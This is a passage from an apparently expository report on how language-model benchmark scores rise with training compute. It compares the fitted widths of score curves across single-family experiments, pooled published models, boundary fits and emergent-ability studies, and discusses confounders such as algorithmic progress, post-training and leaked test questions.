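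The two-step method can still do well on an average. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) reports a forecast of CORE, a combined score over 22 tasks. The forecast predicts 17 of the tasks separately and scales up their average to estimate the full score. For a model of 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP that was not included in the fit, the predicted score was 0.384 and the actual score was 0.387. The method uses separate compute-to-loss curves for each architecture, but the same loss-to-accuracy sigmoids for all of them. If architectures share these sigmoids more generally, a new architecture changes a benchmark's width only by changing how fast loss falls with compute.

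### The widths compared

The table below gives the widths implied by these fits. The compute-only constants in Krajewski and colleagues' paper can't be right as labelled, because they would give every model a perfect score. The first twelve widths therefore come from the paper's second formula, which has separate exponents for parameters and tokens, again with 20 tokens per parameter. The scores in those rows are approximate averages for the larger models used to test the compute-only formula, inferred from the ratio of that formula's absolute error to its relative error. The scores in the ladder rows are those of the 13-billion-parameter model.

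| Benchmark | Compute of the fitted models (FLOP) | Normalised score reached | Width in OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 10¹⁸ to 3.8 × 10²² | 0.58 | 3.7 |
| HellaSwag (everyday scenes) | 10¹⁸ to 3.8 × 10²² | 0.73 | 4.9 |
| SciQ (science exams) | 10¹⁸ to 3.8 × 10²² | 0.9 | 5.1 |
| WinoGrande (ambiguous pronouns) | 10¹⁸ to 3.8 × 10²² | 0.45 | 6.0 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 10¹⁸ to 3.8 × 10²² | 0.42 | 6.5 |
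| ARC-Easy (school science) | 10¹⁸ to 3.8 × 10²² | 0.70 | 7.1 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 10¹⁸ to 3.8 × 10²² | 0.39 | 7.2 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 10¹⁸ to 3.8 × 10²² | 0.75 | 7.8 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 10¹⁸ to 3.8 × 10²² | 0.33 | 8.0 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 10¹⁸ to 3.8 × 10²² | 0.60 | 10.4 |
| WebQS (facts people search for) | 10¹⁸ to 3.8 × 10²² | 0.23 | 11.6 |
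| LBPP (harder programming) | 10¹⁸ to 3.8 × 10²² | 0.11 | 16 |
| HellaSwag, ladder | 4 × 10¹⁸ to 2 × 10²¹ | 0.78 | about 6 |
| CommonsenseQA, ladder | 4 × 10¹⁸ to 2 × 10²¹ | 0.68 | about 19 |
| Six other benchmarks, ladder | 4 × 10¹⁸ to 2 × 10²¹ | 0.31 to 0.83 | never reaches 90% |

The widest curves are the least reliable. The compute-only constants, when read in the way that best matches the reported accuracies, give widths within half an OOM of these for nine of the twelve benchmarks. The exceptions are PIQA, WebQS and LBPP. LBPP's width drops from 16 OOMs to about 10, and its fit is poorly constrained because the models had barely started to solve its problems.

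Even the narrowest width, for GSM8K, depends on extrapolation. The fitted curve reaches 10% at about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP and 90% at about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The latter is nearly 80 times the compute of the largest model in the experiment.

GSM8K's curve also depends heavily on the training data. A tenth of the original mix was worked mathematics. Krajewski and colleagues trained a second set of models on C4, a collection of general web text, with up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. At that compute, the formula for the original mix gives a GSM8K score of about 38%, but the models trained on C4 scored no better than chance on mathematics and programming. They still improved predictably on eight of the other benchmarks.

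### Tasks without a predictable curve

The studies so far mostly report benchmarks where scores scaled predictably. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalyzed existing results and found predictable scaling in only 39% of cases. On the other tasks, scores were noisy, showed no trend, jumped suddenly, or got worse as the models improved. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment, such as measuring loss on a different text, could also change the pattern.

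Their standard was demanding, since they looked for a roughly straight line after a simple transformation of the score. A task whose scores follow an ordinary S-curve could fail that test if most of the models were still on the flat part of the curve. But the more successful studies had excluded some tasks or runs. Bhagia and colleagues dropped BoolQ and WinoGrande because scores on them did not rise steadily along the ladder. Krajewski and colleagues left out runs that scored less than 5 points above chance when they fitted their compute-only formula.

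Scores that look unpredictable in small models may become predictable in larger ones. On WinoGrande, where the ladder could not predict scores well, the direct formula was off by only 1.2 points. But more narrowly defined scores tend to be less regular. Krajewski and colleagues also compared the score on each MMLU subject with the overall score across their models. Sociology scores accounted for 99% of the variation in the overall score, but abstract algebra scores accounted for only 52% and global facts scores for 24%. Some of this irregularity is probably noise, because a single subject has far fewer questions than the whole benchmark.

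*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) explains a further difficulty with multiple-choice questions. A model's loss on a question depends only on the probability it gives to the right answer, but whether it answers correctly also depends on the probabilities it gives to the wrong options.

Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 30% and no wrong option more than 25%, so it gets the question right. A larger model might give the right answer 35% but one wrong option 40%. Its loss is lower, but it gets the question wrong. To predict accuracy, a researcher would have to predict how the probability of each wrong option changes with compute, and those changes are much less regular than the fall in loss.

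When Bhagia and colleagues included the wrong answer options in the loss, the relative error of their MMLU forecasts rose from about 1% to between 18% and 20%. This loss followed accuracy more closely on some benchmarks, but it was harder to extrapolate, and errors in it led to larger errors in the predicted accuracy.

Krajewski and colleagues, however, found that several measures of loss followed benchmark accuracy closely, explaining over 95% of the variation. This does not contradict Schaeffer and colleagues, because within one model family the fluctuations on individual questions may largely cancel out over a whole benchmark, and the wrong options are the same for every model.

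The width of a task depends on the details of the test as well as on the training recipe. If the writers of a test replaced its wrong options with more tempting ones, models would need more compute to pass it, even though it would test the same knowledge. The choice of answer format and training data can matter as much, as the ladder and the C4 experiment showed. For some tests, the curve is too irregular to measure a width at all.

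### The missing top of the curve

The largest runs in the Apple experiment reached a normalised score of about 90% only on SciQ. On the other benchmarks, the upper end of the width depends on the chosen formula and the assumed ceiling. Krajewski and colleagues normally set the ceiling at 100%, but they also estimated it from the data. On HellaSwag the estimate was 91%, and the average error on larger models fell from 3.0 points to 0.8. Measuring from 10% to 90% of that ceiling on the original curve reduces the width from 4.9 OOMs to 3.9.

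A formula that accurately predicts the scores of slightly larger models may still have the wrong ceiling. On WebQS, the estimated ceiling was only 51%, which Krajewski and colleagues considered unlikely to be correct. Yet the formula with this ceiling predicted the larger models' scores to within 0.3 points, while one with a ceiling of 100% missed by 1.7 points. The two formulas nearly agree over the tested range, but only the second implies that models will eventually answer almost every question.

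The extrapolated part of a fit can be far off. On ARC-Challenge, the Apple fit reaches 90% at about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, but the largest Llama 3 model scored above 95% with about a sixtieth of that compute. This isn't a clean test, because Meta used different training data and put the questions in a different format. A clean test would require a family trained with one recipe up to a near-perfect score. For the harder benchmarks, that would mean training models at several scales, up to frontier size.

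## Comparisons across published models

Developers have released thousands of language models, and anyone can look up or measure their scores. Pooling these models usually covers a wider range of compute than a single family does, and it includes models much larger than most researchers could afford to train. But the models differ in much more than compute. They come from different years and developers, learned from different data, and often had extra training after the main run. These differences also affect scores, so they can make the rise from a low score to a near-perfect one appear to take more or less compute than it does.

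### How better algorithms distort the curve

Large models tend to be recent, so they also benefit from better algorithms. Suppose a developer releases one model a year, each with ten times the training compute of the one before, and better algorithms multiply effective compute by about three (half an OOM) each year. If benchmark scores follow a logistic curve in effective compute with k = 1, the true width is 4.4 OOMs.

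| Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Effective compute, year-1 terms | Score | Score with year-1 algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10²² | 10²² | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 10²³ | 3 × 10²³ | 32% | 22% |
| 3 | 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ | 68% | 44% |
| 4 | 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁶ | 90% | 68% |

Plotted against raw training compute, the score rises from 10% to 90% over 3 orders of magnitude (OOMs). But a developer who kept the first year's algorithms would reach only 68% with the same compute and would need another 1.5 OOMs to reach 90%. In general, if better algorithms add g OOMs of effective compute for every OOM of raw compute, the rise spans 1 / (1 + g) times as many OOMs of raw compute as it would with fixed algorithms.

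The curve can also look too wide if many of the later models in the sample are small, because better algorithms then raise its lower end instead of its upper end.

### Adjusting compute for over-training

Developers often over-train small models, so two models with the same training compute can have different losses. This difference is fairly easy to correct. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (David Owen, 2023) uses scaled compute, which is the least compute that could reach a model's estimated loss if divided optimally between parameters and training tokens.

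*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) uses the same measure and explains how to calculate it. The Chinchilla formula estimates a model's loss from its numbers of parameters and training tokens, and is then solved for the least compute that would reach that loss, which is the model's scaled compute. With the published exponents, a model with a quarter of the optimal number of parameters for its compute budget and four times the optimal number of tokens has a scaled compute of about 55% of its raw compute. The adjustment can't account for better data or algorithms, because the formula uses only the numbers of parameters and tokens.

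Epoch AI collected results for 36 model sizes from 11 architectures, covering five orders of magnitude of compute. The benchmarks were MMLU, BIG-Bench (a large, varied collection of language tasks) and BIG-Bench Hard (a selection of BIG-Bench's more difficult tasks). Overall scores on BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU rose fairly smoothly with compute and fitted a sigmoid. To test the fits, Epoch AI left out the models with the most scaled compute and predicted their scores from the rest. Predictions of overall scores one order of magnitude ahead were off by 6 percentage points on average.

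Scores on single tasks were harder to predict than overall scores. The error was below 10% for over half of the tasks but much larger for some, especially those scored as multiple choice. Some tasks had curves that were clearly not sigmoid. Even forecasts of overall scores needed data from models that had already made some progress, because low scores gave little indication that a steep rise would follow.

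An error of 6 points in the score corresponds to a larger error in compute where the curve is flatter. On a logistic curve with k = 1, the compute error is about 0.2 OOMs at the midpoint and 0.7 OOMs at a score of 90%. A forecast can therefore be close on the score but far off on the compute needed for a near-perfect score.

The study's own forecast has this kind of uncertainty. It projected that models would exceed 80% on BIG-Bench, which it took as human-level performance, at around 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of scaled compute. It put the probability that they would do so by 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 0.9 OOMs more, at about 90%. The projection to 80% was an extrapolation, as was the upper end of the curve in most of the single-family experiments.

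### Measuring capability in Llama-2 compute

Ruan and colleagues tried to correct for differences in the whole training recipe. They assumed that all model families share a few underlying capabilities and differ only in how efficiently they turn training compute into those capabilities.

"Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance" uses scores on eight benchmarks for 77 models from 21 families. It applies principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of scores that best account for the differences between models. The first component is roughly an average of all eight benchmarks and accounts for nearly 80% of the variation. The second gives more weight to mathematics and programming, and the third mainly to programming. Together the three account for about 97%.

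Within each family, the first component rose in a nearly straight line with OOMs of compute, but the lines had different slopes and heights:

capability = θ × log₁₀(compute) + ν

θ and ν are constants for each family. A family with a higher line reaches the same capability with less compute.

Ruan and colleagues predicted scores on a new task by fitting a sigmoid to the three components across all families. They then converted each model's position on the sigmoid into the compute that a model from Meta's Llama-2 family would have needed to reach the same position. This is a kind of effective compute, measured relative to Llama-2's training methods instead of those of a base year.

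Ruan and colleagues tested their method by fitting it to 47 models trained with no more compute than the smallest Llama-2 model (8.4 × 10²² FLOP) and predicting the scores of 30 larger models. The cutoff was lower for arithmetic tasks, which many of the smaller models could already do. The method's predictions were much more accurate than predictions based on raw compute. They also published their formulas in advance, and most gave good predictions for 20 later models, including the largest Llama 3.1 model.

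Each width below is 4.39 divided by the slope of the corresponding formula. In the GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard rows, "step by step" means the prompt led the model to write out its reasoning before the answer.

| Task | Steepness (k) | Width in Llama-2 OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| Three-digit subtraction | 5.50 | 0.8 |
| Questions in Persian | 2.32 | 1.9 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 2.22 | 2.0 |
| GSM8K, step by step, most common of five answers | 2.19 | 2.0 |
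| GSM8K, step by step | 2.04 | 2.2 |
| Word unscrambling | 2.00 | 2.2 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, step by step | 1.62 | 2.7 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, plain prompt | 1.26 | 3.5 |
| GSM8K, plain prompt | 1.09 | 4.0 |
| AgentBench (tasks with many actions) | 1.00 | 4.4 |
| AgentBoard (tasks with many actions) | 0.98 | 4.5 |

The four narrow tasks have widths of about 2 OOMs or less. BIG-Bench Hard and the two agent benchmarks each combine different kinds of tasks, and their curves are wider, as the averaging formula predicts. The prompt affects the width about as much as the mix of tasks does. For the same models, asking for reasoning steps reduces the width of GSM8K from 4.0 to 2.2 OOMs. The single-family experiment at Apple implied 3.7 OOMs for GSM8K.

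The conversion to Llama-2 compute is the main weakness. Llama-2 has only three sizes (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters), which cover about one order of magnitude of compute but set the scale for the whole curve. If their slope is 20% too steep, every width in the table is about 17% too small.

### Separating compute from date and developer

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, kept raw training compute but estimated the effects of release date and developer separately. Their sample is 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. The benchmark is MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten answer options per question. They fitted

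logit(score) = constant + k × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

with one value for each of three release periods and one for each major developer or group of smaller developers. The remainder is whatever is particular to a model. They estimated k at 0.79, which implies a width of about 5.6 OOMs. MMLU-Pro covers many subjects, so part of this width is again the spread between them.

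Dividing any of the other terms by k converts it into OOMs of compute, which shows how large the confounders are.

| Source of the difference | Equivalent factor of compute | OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| Shared progress, first period to last | 7.5 | 0.9 |
| DeepSeek compared with small developers | 2.3 | 0.4 |
| Microsoft compared with small developers | 60.5 | 1.8 |
| Efficient and inefficient models of the same developer and period (90th and 10th percentiles) | 41 | 1.6 |

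Across all 809 models, compute explained only 32% of the variation in scores. Microsoft's large advantage may come partly from its small Phi models, which were trained on synthetic text, perhaps by distillation from a larger model. Efficient small models like these raise scores at the low-compute end of a pooled curve, which makes the curve look wider.

Mertens and colleagues estimate that, at the frontier, the compute of the best model grew by a factor of nearly 5,000 (3.7 OOMs), while shared progress was equivalent to 0.9 OOMs of compute. This makes g about 0.24 in the formula from the invented example. A chart of successive top models against raw compute would therefore show a width of about 4.5 OOMs when the true width was 5.6 OOMs.

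The effect was much stronger below the frontier. The compute needed for a normalised score of 15% on MMLU-Pro fell by a factor of 50 among the major developers, and by a factor of nearly 8,000 when small developers were included. An analyst who ignored dates and developers could get almost any slope from a sample with many of these later, smaller models.

The correction for date assumes that better algorithms save the same proportion of compute for every model, but experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggest that such uniform savings are only a minor share of the total. If the remaining savings are proportionally greater for large training runs, which are at the upper end of the curve, the estimated width is too small even with a separate term for each period.

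The effects of compute and algorithms are also hard to separate because compute grew over the same years that algorithms improved. Ho and colleagues point out that if compute contributed less to a given rise in capability, algorithmic progress must have contributed more. An error in one estimate therefore causes an opposite error in the other.

### The upper boundary of scores

The average model is not always the relevant one. A developer planning a training run may prefer to know what a good recipe can achieve with a given budget. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimate the score that 98% of models with a given amount of pretraining compute do not exceed. They use the compute of the base model, before any post-training (further training on instructions, feedback or a special subject). Their formula is

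boundary score = y₀ + L × σ(a + β × log₁₀(compute))

where y₀ is the floor, y₀ + L is the ceiling, and a and β set the position and steepness. The width from 10% to 90% of the way between floor and ceiling is 4.39 ÷ β.

Zhang and colleagues fitted the curve by quantile regression, which here penalises a point above the curve about 49 times as heavily as one the same distance below it. An ordinary curve fit would penalise the two equally. The heavier penalty pushes the curve up until only about 2% of models lie above it.

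The analysis doesn't simply take the highest score at each level of compute, because a popular base model has more chances at a lucky result. The leaderboard data include 633 models derived from Llama 3 8B, for example, but only a few dozen for many other base models.

The data include about 5,000 existing evaluations, mostly from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of freely available models. Zhang and colleagues evaluated more than 2,000 additional models, released up to March 2026. The table gives the boundary at 10²⁴ FLOP for the leaderboard's six benchmarks, in raw accuracy.

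| Benchmark | Boundary at 10²⁴ FLOP | Change in later models | Gain from post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 82.8% | Some rise, mainly early | Large |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 70.0% | Stable | Small |
| MATH Level 5 (hardest competition problems) | 53.9% | Clear rise | Large |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.4% | Stable | Small |
| MUSR (reasoning about long stories) | 53.5% | Stable | Small |
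| MMLU-Pro (knowledge in many subjects) | 56.3% | Stable | Small |

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* tested whether a boundary moved by fitting it to models from one period and measuring the share of models from the next period that lay above it. For the four stable benchmarks, the share was within 2 percentage points of the intended 2%. An independent reproduction using the published scores found that about 4.5% of later models exceeded the boundaries for MATH Level 5 and IFEval.

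For models with 13 billion parameters, Zhang and colleagues estimate that the boundary for MATH Level 5 rose from 3% at the earliest date in their data to 94% at the latest. On MMLU-Pro, it rose from 15% to 52%. Some of both increases is due to compute, because developers trained later models of the same size on more text. The added compute may explain much of the rise on MMLU-Pro, since the boundary there was fairly stable at a given amount of compute.

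The published values show how far up each curve the best models were, but they don't give the slope, which is also needed to calculate a width. With a chance level of 10% and a ceiling of 100%, the MMLU-Pro boundary at 10²⁴ FLOP is a normalised score of 51%, near the midpoint. GPQA has four options per question, so its chance level is 25% and its boundary is a normalised score of only 23%. If the MMLU-Pro boundary had the slope that Mertens and colleagues found for the average model, it would reach 90% after another 2.7 OOMs, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The best recipes may well have a different slope.

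The width for MATH Level 5 changed over the years. Its boundary rose mainly for models trained with a lot of compute and hardly at all for those trained with little, so the curve got steeper. A width fitted to all the years together would mix the effect of compute with the effect of better training in mathematics.

Zhang and colleagues found that a more flexible curve fitted later models no better than the sigmoid. The sigmoid's advantage over a flat line, which ignores compute, was modest. The share of later models below the boundary missed its target by 2.2 percentage points on average for the sigmoid and 3.6 points for the flat line. These tests covered only levels of compute that earlier models had already reached, so they provide little evidence about extrapolation.

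### Forecasts from compute and from release dates

If algorithms improve as training runs grow, a model's release date may predict its score as well as its compute does. Pimpale and colleagues compared six ways of forecasting the same six leaderboard benchmarks, using 38 models. One method fits a sigmoid directly to scaled compute, and another fits one to release date. The other four use a straight line to predict a general measure of capability from compute or date, then a sigmoid to convert that measure to a benchmark score. The measure is either the first principal component from Ruan and colleagues' method or the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers.

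The researchers sorted the models by release date into four groups, fitted each method to the earlier groups and used it to predict the next one. They counted errors only for frontier models, meaning those that scored higher than every model with less compute or an earlier date.

| Route from input to benchmark score | Error using compute | Error using release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
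| Through Chatbot Arena rating | 19.7 points | 9.5 points |
| Through first principal component | 10.5 points | 8.2 points |

The errors are root mean squares, which give extra weight to large misses. Date was the better input for both two-step routes, probably because it reflects better algorithms as well as growing compute. But date works only for frontier models, because developers release small and large models at the same time. When Pimpale and colleagues tested sigmoids on all the models, the error was 14.6 points for date and 10.2 for compute. It was 6.8 points for the first principal component, which comes from the models' actual scores on other benchmarks.

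The worst result, 19.7 points, came from the method that first estimated Chatbot Arena ratings from scaled compute, even though a straight line explained at least 91% of the variation in those ratings among frontier models. A good fit to existing models therefore did not guarantee a good forecast. The ranking of the methods is uncertain because there were few frontier models and some test periods lasted only two months. The test is also too short to check whether a curve fitted to low scores correctly predicts the compute needed to reach the top of a benchmark.

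### Post-training, leaked questions and uncertain compute

Post-training can raise a score a lot without adding to pretraining compute. If it added the same amount to every model's log-odds, the curve's midpoint would move but its width would stay the same. In practice, the effect depends on the benchmark and the model. On MMLU-Pro, pretrained models were already close to the boundary that Zhang and colleagues found for post-trained ones, so the width should change little. On MATH Level 5, the gains were large, and if they were mostly in the newest and largest models, the pooled curve is too steep and understates the width.

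The software around a model has a similar effect. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% with Pimpale and colleagues' simple setup and 62% with the best public setup they knew of. On a logistic curve with k = 1, that difference corresponds to 1.2 OOMs of training compute. A benchmark chart that mixes simple setups for old models with elaborate ones for new models will therefore make the rise from low to near-perfect scores appear to take less training compute than it does.

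A model may also have seen the test questions, or very similar ones, during training. Zhang and colleagues mention a model based on Llama 3.2 1B, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, that scored 83% on BIG-Bench Hard and 48% on MATH Level 5. The next best model with the same base scored 36% and 8%. The researchers did not investigate the cause, but leaked questions or training aimed at the benchmark can produce such isolated jumps.

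How leaks affect the width depends on which models benefit. Leaks that help small models raise the lower end of the curve and flatten it, while leaks that mainly help later, larger models make it steeper. An older version of the leaderboard seems to show this flattening. By the third of four periods, more compute improved the best scores little or not at all on every benchmark except MMLU. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the other benchmarks were too old or badly contaminated.

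They also checked whether questions from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, had leaked. If they had, models released after the competition should do better on it than their scores on an older mathematics benchmark would predict. Across 90 models, the later ones had a small advantage, but it could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15).

Errors in the compute estimates make a curve look too wide. Developers of most frontier models no longer publish their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it. If the errors are random, they scatter the points sideways, and a regression of log-odds on compute finds a slope that is too shallow:

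estimated k = true k × variance of true compute ÷ (variance of true compute + variance of errors)

Both variances are in squared OOMs. In Mertens and colleagues' sample, models at the 95th percentile used 1,321 times as much compute as those at the 5th, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.95 OOMs. If the compute estimates were typically off by a factor of three, the measured width would be about 25% too large. The overestimate would be larger in a regression that also controls for date and developer, because these controls remove some of the true variation in compute but not the errors.

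Real differences in efficiency can also widen the curve if the analyst fits it to the average score at each level of compute. Models trained with the same compute can have different midpoints, so averaging their scores widens the curve in the same way as averaging over tasks. The 41-fold gap between efficient and inefficient models corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.6 OOMs. This would widen a task curve with k = 2 by about 22%, from 2.2 to 2.7 OOMs, but would widen a curve as wide as MMLU-Pro's by only about 4%.

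## Single tasks: abrupt and gradual rises

Most of the widths so far are for benchmarks that average over many tasks, and averaging makes the benchmark's curve wider than the curves for individual tasks. In Ruan and colleagues' comparison of published models, scores on the four tasks with the narrowest curves rose over only 0.8 to 2.2 OOMs. Since 2022, researchers have disagreed about whether models improve gradually on tasks like these or jump from failure to success.

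### Sudden and steady tasks in BIG-Bench

BIG-Bench, the large collection of language tasks that Epoch AI used in its forecasts, comes with two measures of a curve's shape. Linearity is high when scores improve steadily with scale, and breakthroughness is high when most of the improvement comes in one step. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, give the formula for sudden improvement under the name "emergence score":

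emergence score = ± (highest score − lowest score) ÷ √(median of the squared steps)

A step is the change in score from one model size to the next. The sign is positive if the model with the highest score is larger than the model with the lowest score. A single big jump increases the top of the fraction but hardly affects the median.

Suppose eight models take two tests. On the first, each model scores 10 points more than the one before, from 0 to 70. On the second, the score rises by one point per model from 0 to 6, then jumps to 70 with the eighth model. The emergence score is 7 for the first test and 70 for the second. If the formula used the mean instead of the median, the scores would be 7 and 2.9, so the test with steady improvement would score higher than the one with the sudden jump.

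The emergence score is a poor measure of width, because its formula doesn't include compute. GPT-3's two largest sizes are 1.1 OOMs apart, while its other neighboring sizes are 0.2 to 0.5 OOMs apart. A task that improved by the same number of points per OOM throughout would therefore get an emergence score of 9.5 on these models, compared with 7 on eight evenly spaced ones.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) sorted 210 BIG-Bench tasks by looking at their curves. The largest model it considered was Google's PaLM, trained with 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

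| Shape of the curve | Number of tasks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth rise | 58 | General knowledge, unit conversion, simple arithmetic |
| Near chance, then well above it | 67 | Word unscrambling, logical deduction, English proverbs |
| Near chance for every model | 45 | Sudoku, checkmate in one move, multistep arithmetic |
| No clear pattern, or too little data | 40 | Spelling bee, moral permissibility |

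On about half of the tasks where larger models did better, scores stayed flat at first before rising. This pattern was most common in tasks labelled as analogical reasoning, word sense disambiguation or truthfulness. It was less common in mathematics and arithmetic tasks, which surprised Wei and colleagues because some of the first known jumps were in arithmetic. They found no clear rule for which kinds of task show sudden rises.

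### Where abilities first appeared

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They listed the training compute at which each ability first appeared. The table below gives some of their examples, with the next smaller model in the same family for comparison.

| Ability | Family | Next smaller model (FLOP) | First model with the ability (FLOP) | Gap in OOMs |
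|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 1.2 × 10²² | 2.3 × 10²² | 0.3 |
| Recognising toxic comments | Gopher | 2.5 × 10²¹ | 1.3 × 10²² | 0.7 |
| Telling apart the senses of a word | PaLM | 2.9 × 10²³ | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 0.9 |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 2.3 × 10²² | 3.1 × 10²³ | 1.1 |
| Truthful answers (TruthfulQA) | Gopher | 1.3 × 10²² | 5.5 × 10²³ | 1.6 |
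| MMLU, 30 subjects | Chinchilla | 8.5 × 10²¹ | 5.6 × 10²³ | 1.8 |

The gap in compute between the last model that scores at chance and the first that scores above it shows how precisely we know where the rise began. It doesn't measure how much compute the full rise takes, because the first model above chance may still be far from a near-perfect score. Gopher and Chinchilla each had only four sizes, and PaLM had three, so there was often no model between one at chance and one well above it.

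Scores from two models give little information about the width of a rise. Suppose a test has 100 open questions. One model gets none right, and the next, with 1.1 OOMs more compute, gets half right. The smaller model's true success rate could easily be as high as 3%. If it is 3%, a logistic curve through the two points is 1.4 OOMs wide. If it is 0.1%, the width is 0.7 OOMs, and if it is zero, the rise could be an instant jump. Some real tests are even smaller. One task that Wei and colleagues examined in detail had only 32 questions.

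The thresholds also depend on how a model is trained. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, the largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models scored near chance, but the mid-sized PaLM model did better than either with less training compute. Wei and colleagues suggest that PaLM's training data, which included more code and more text in other languages, may have helped.

A flat curve can also mislead researchers about what a model needs. After the largest GPT-3 model failed the test on word senses, its developers suggested that the architecture might be the cause. PaLM later did better than chance with about eight times as much compute and without a major change to the architecture.

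### What all-or-nothing scoring does

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that many of the reported jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Under exact-match scoring, a ten-token answer scores zero unless all ten tokens are right. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, the answer is right with probability p¹⁰. When p rises from 0.80 to 0.98, the score rises from 11% to 82%.

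Their mathematical example assumes that the loss per token falls as a power law in the number of parameters, N. With constants c and a, this gives the following score for an answer of L tokens:

score = exp(−L × (c ÷ N)^a)

Since all the GPT-3 models trained on the same amount of text, an OOM increase in parameters is also an OOM increase in compute. The curve then has the same form as the one Krajewski and colleagues fitted to benchmark scores, so its width is 1.34 ÷ a OOMs. Making the answer ten times longer moves the curve 1 ÷ a OOMs to the right without changing its width.

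If p follows a logistic curve instead, exact-match scoring narrows the rise, but only by 27% for ten tokens and by at most 30% for any length. Under both assumptions, it mainly delays the rise, keeping the score near zero until p reaches about 0.8. A chart that covers only a few OOMs may therefore show the whole-answer score staying flat and then climbing steeply, while p rises gently over the same range because most of its increase came earlier.

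All-or-nothing scoring therefore can't fully explain why some tasks rise over only 2 OOMs. For the power-law curve to be that narrow, a would have to be 0.67, so each OOM of compute would remove 79% of the loss on the task. On general text, each OOM removes only about 30% of the reducible loss. At that rate, the rise would take 8.7 OOMs. If the power law is roughly right, models must improve much faster with compute on these tasks than on text in general.

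### Does partial credit remove the jumps?

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, using four sizes of GPT-3. They replaced exact match with token edit distance, which is roughly the number of tokens that must change to correct an answer. The models' answers were the same, but the scores improved smoothly with size. When they added more test questions, even the smallest model got some problems exactly right, so it had appeared to score zero because the test was too small.

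The experiment shows that the smaller models were making progress that exact match did not detect. It can't show how smoothly performance improved between the two largest models, because they were 1.4 OOMs apart.

In BIG-Bench, over 92% of the jumps that researchers had identified by hand appeared under exact match or multiple-choice accuracy. This would be weaker evidence that the measures cause the jumps if most BIG-Bench tasks used those two measures. A more direct test rescored Google's LaMDA models on multiple-choice tasks where their accuracy had jumped. The jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared error in the probabilities a model gives to the options.

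Wei and colleagues had already found something similar in 2022. On six tasks where scores were flat at first, the loss on the right answers improved even among models that scored near chance. But on three tasks with written answers, scores still rose suddenly under every partial-credit measure they tried. They also pointed out that many of the jumps were on classification tasks, which don't require a long string of correct tokens.

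*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tests the objection on MMLU and C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions. It scores saved versions of models by accuracy, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score. All three began to improve only once the loss on the training text fell below a certain level. The question format may partly explain this. In Bhagia and colleagues' experiment, models learned to answer by letter quite suddenly, and a model that can't yet do this will also score badly on continuous measures.

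Changing how performance is measured removes some jumps but not others. Schaeffer and colleagues said the reported examples of emergent abilities might be products of the analysis, but that they were not claiming language models cannot have such abilities.

A practical reply to their objection is that many real uses are all-or-nothing. A bank transfer is useless to the sender if one digit of the account number is wrong, and one wrong character can stop a program from running. Wei and colleagues considered exact match the only sensible measure for unscrambling words. For uses like these, the exact-match curve shows how much compute a useful model needs, and partial credit is mainly helpful as an early sign of progress.

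A forecaster who treats a rise in p as an early sign still needs to know how p will continue to rise and how strongly errors on different tokens are correlated. In Quanta Magazine (2024), the computer scientist Tianshi Li objected that Schaeffer and colleagues had not explained how to predict which measures will jump, or when.

### Easy and hard questions that cancel out

A flat start can also hide opposite changes on easy and hard questions. Wu and Lo (2025), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 models on six multiple-choice tasks where scores rise suddenly. They ranked the questions by how well models below the threshold for that rise did on them, then plotted the easy and hard questions separately.

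As compute increased, scores on the easy questions improved, got worse, and then improved again, while scores on the hard questions got worse and then improved. The invented scores below show how these patterns can produce a plateau.

| Compute (FLOP) | Easy questions | Hard questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 30% | 20% | 25% |
| 10²¹ | 40% | 10% | 25% |
| 10²² | 35% | 15% | 25% |
| 10²³ | 60% | 25% | 42.5% |
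| 10²⁴ | 85% | 55% | 70% |

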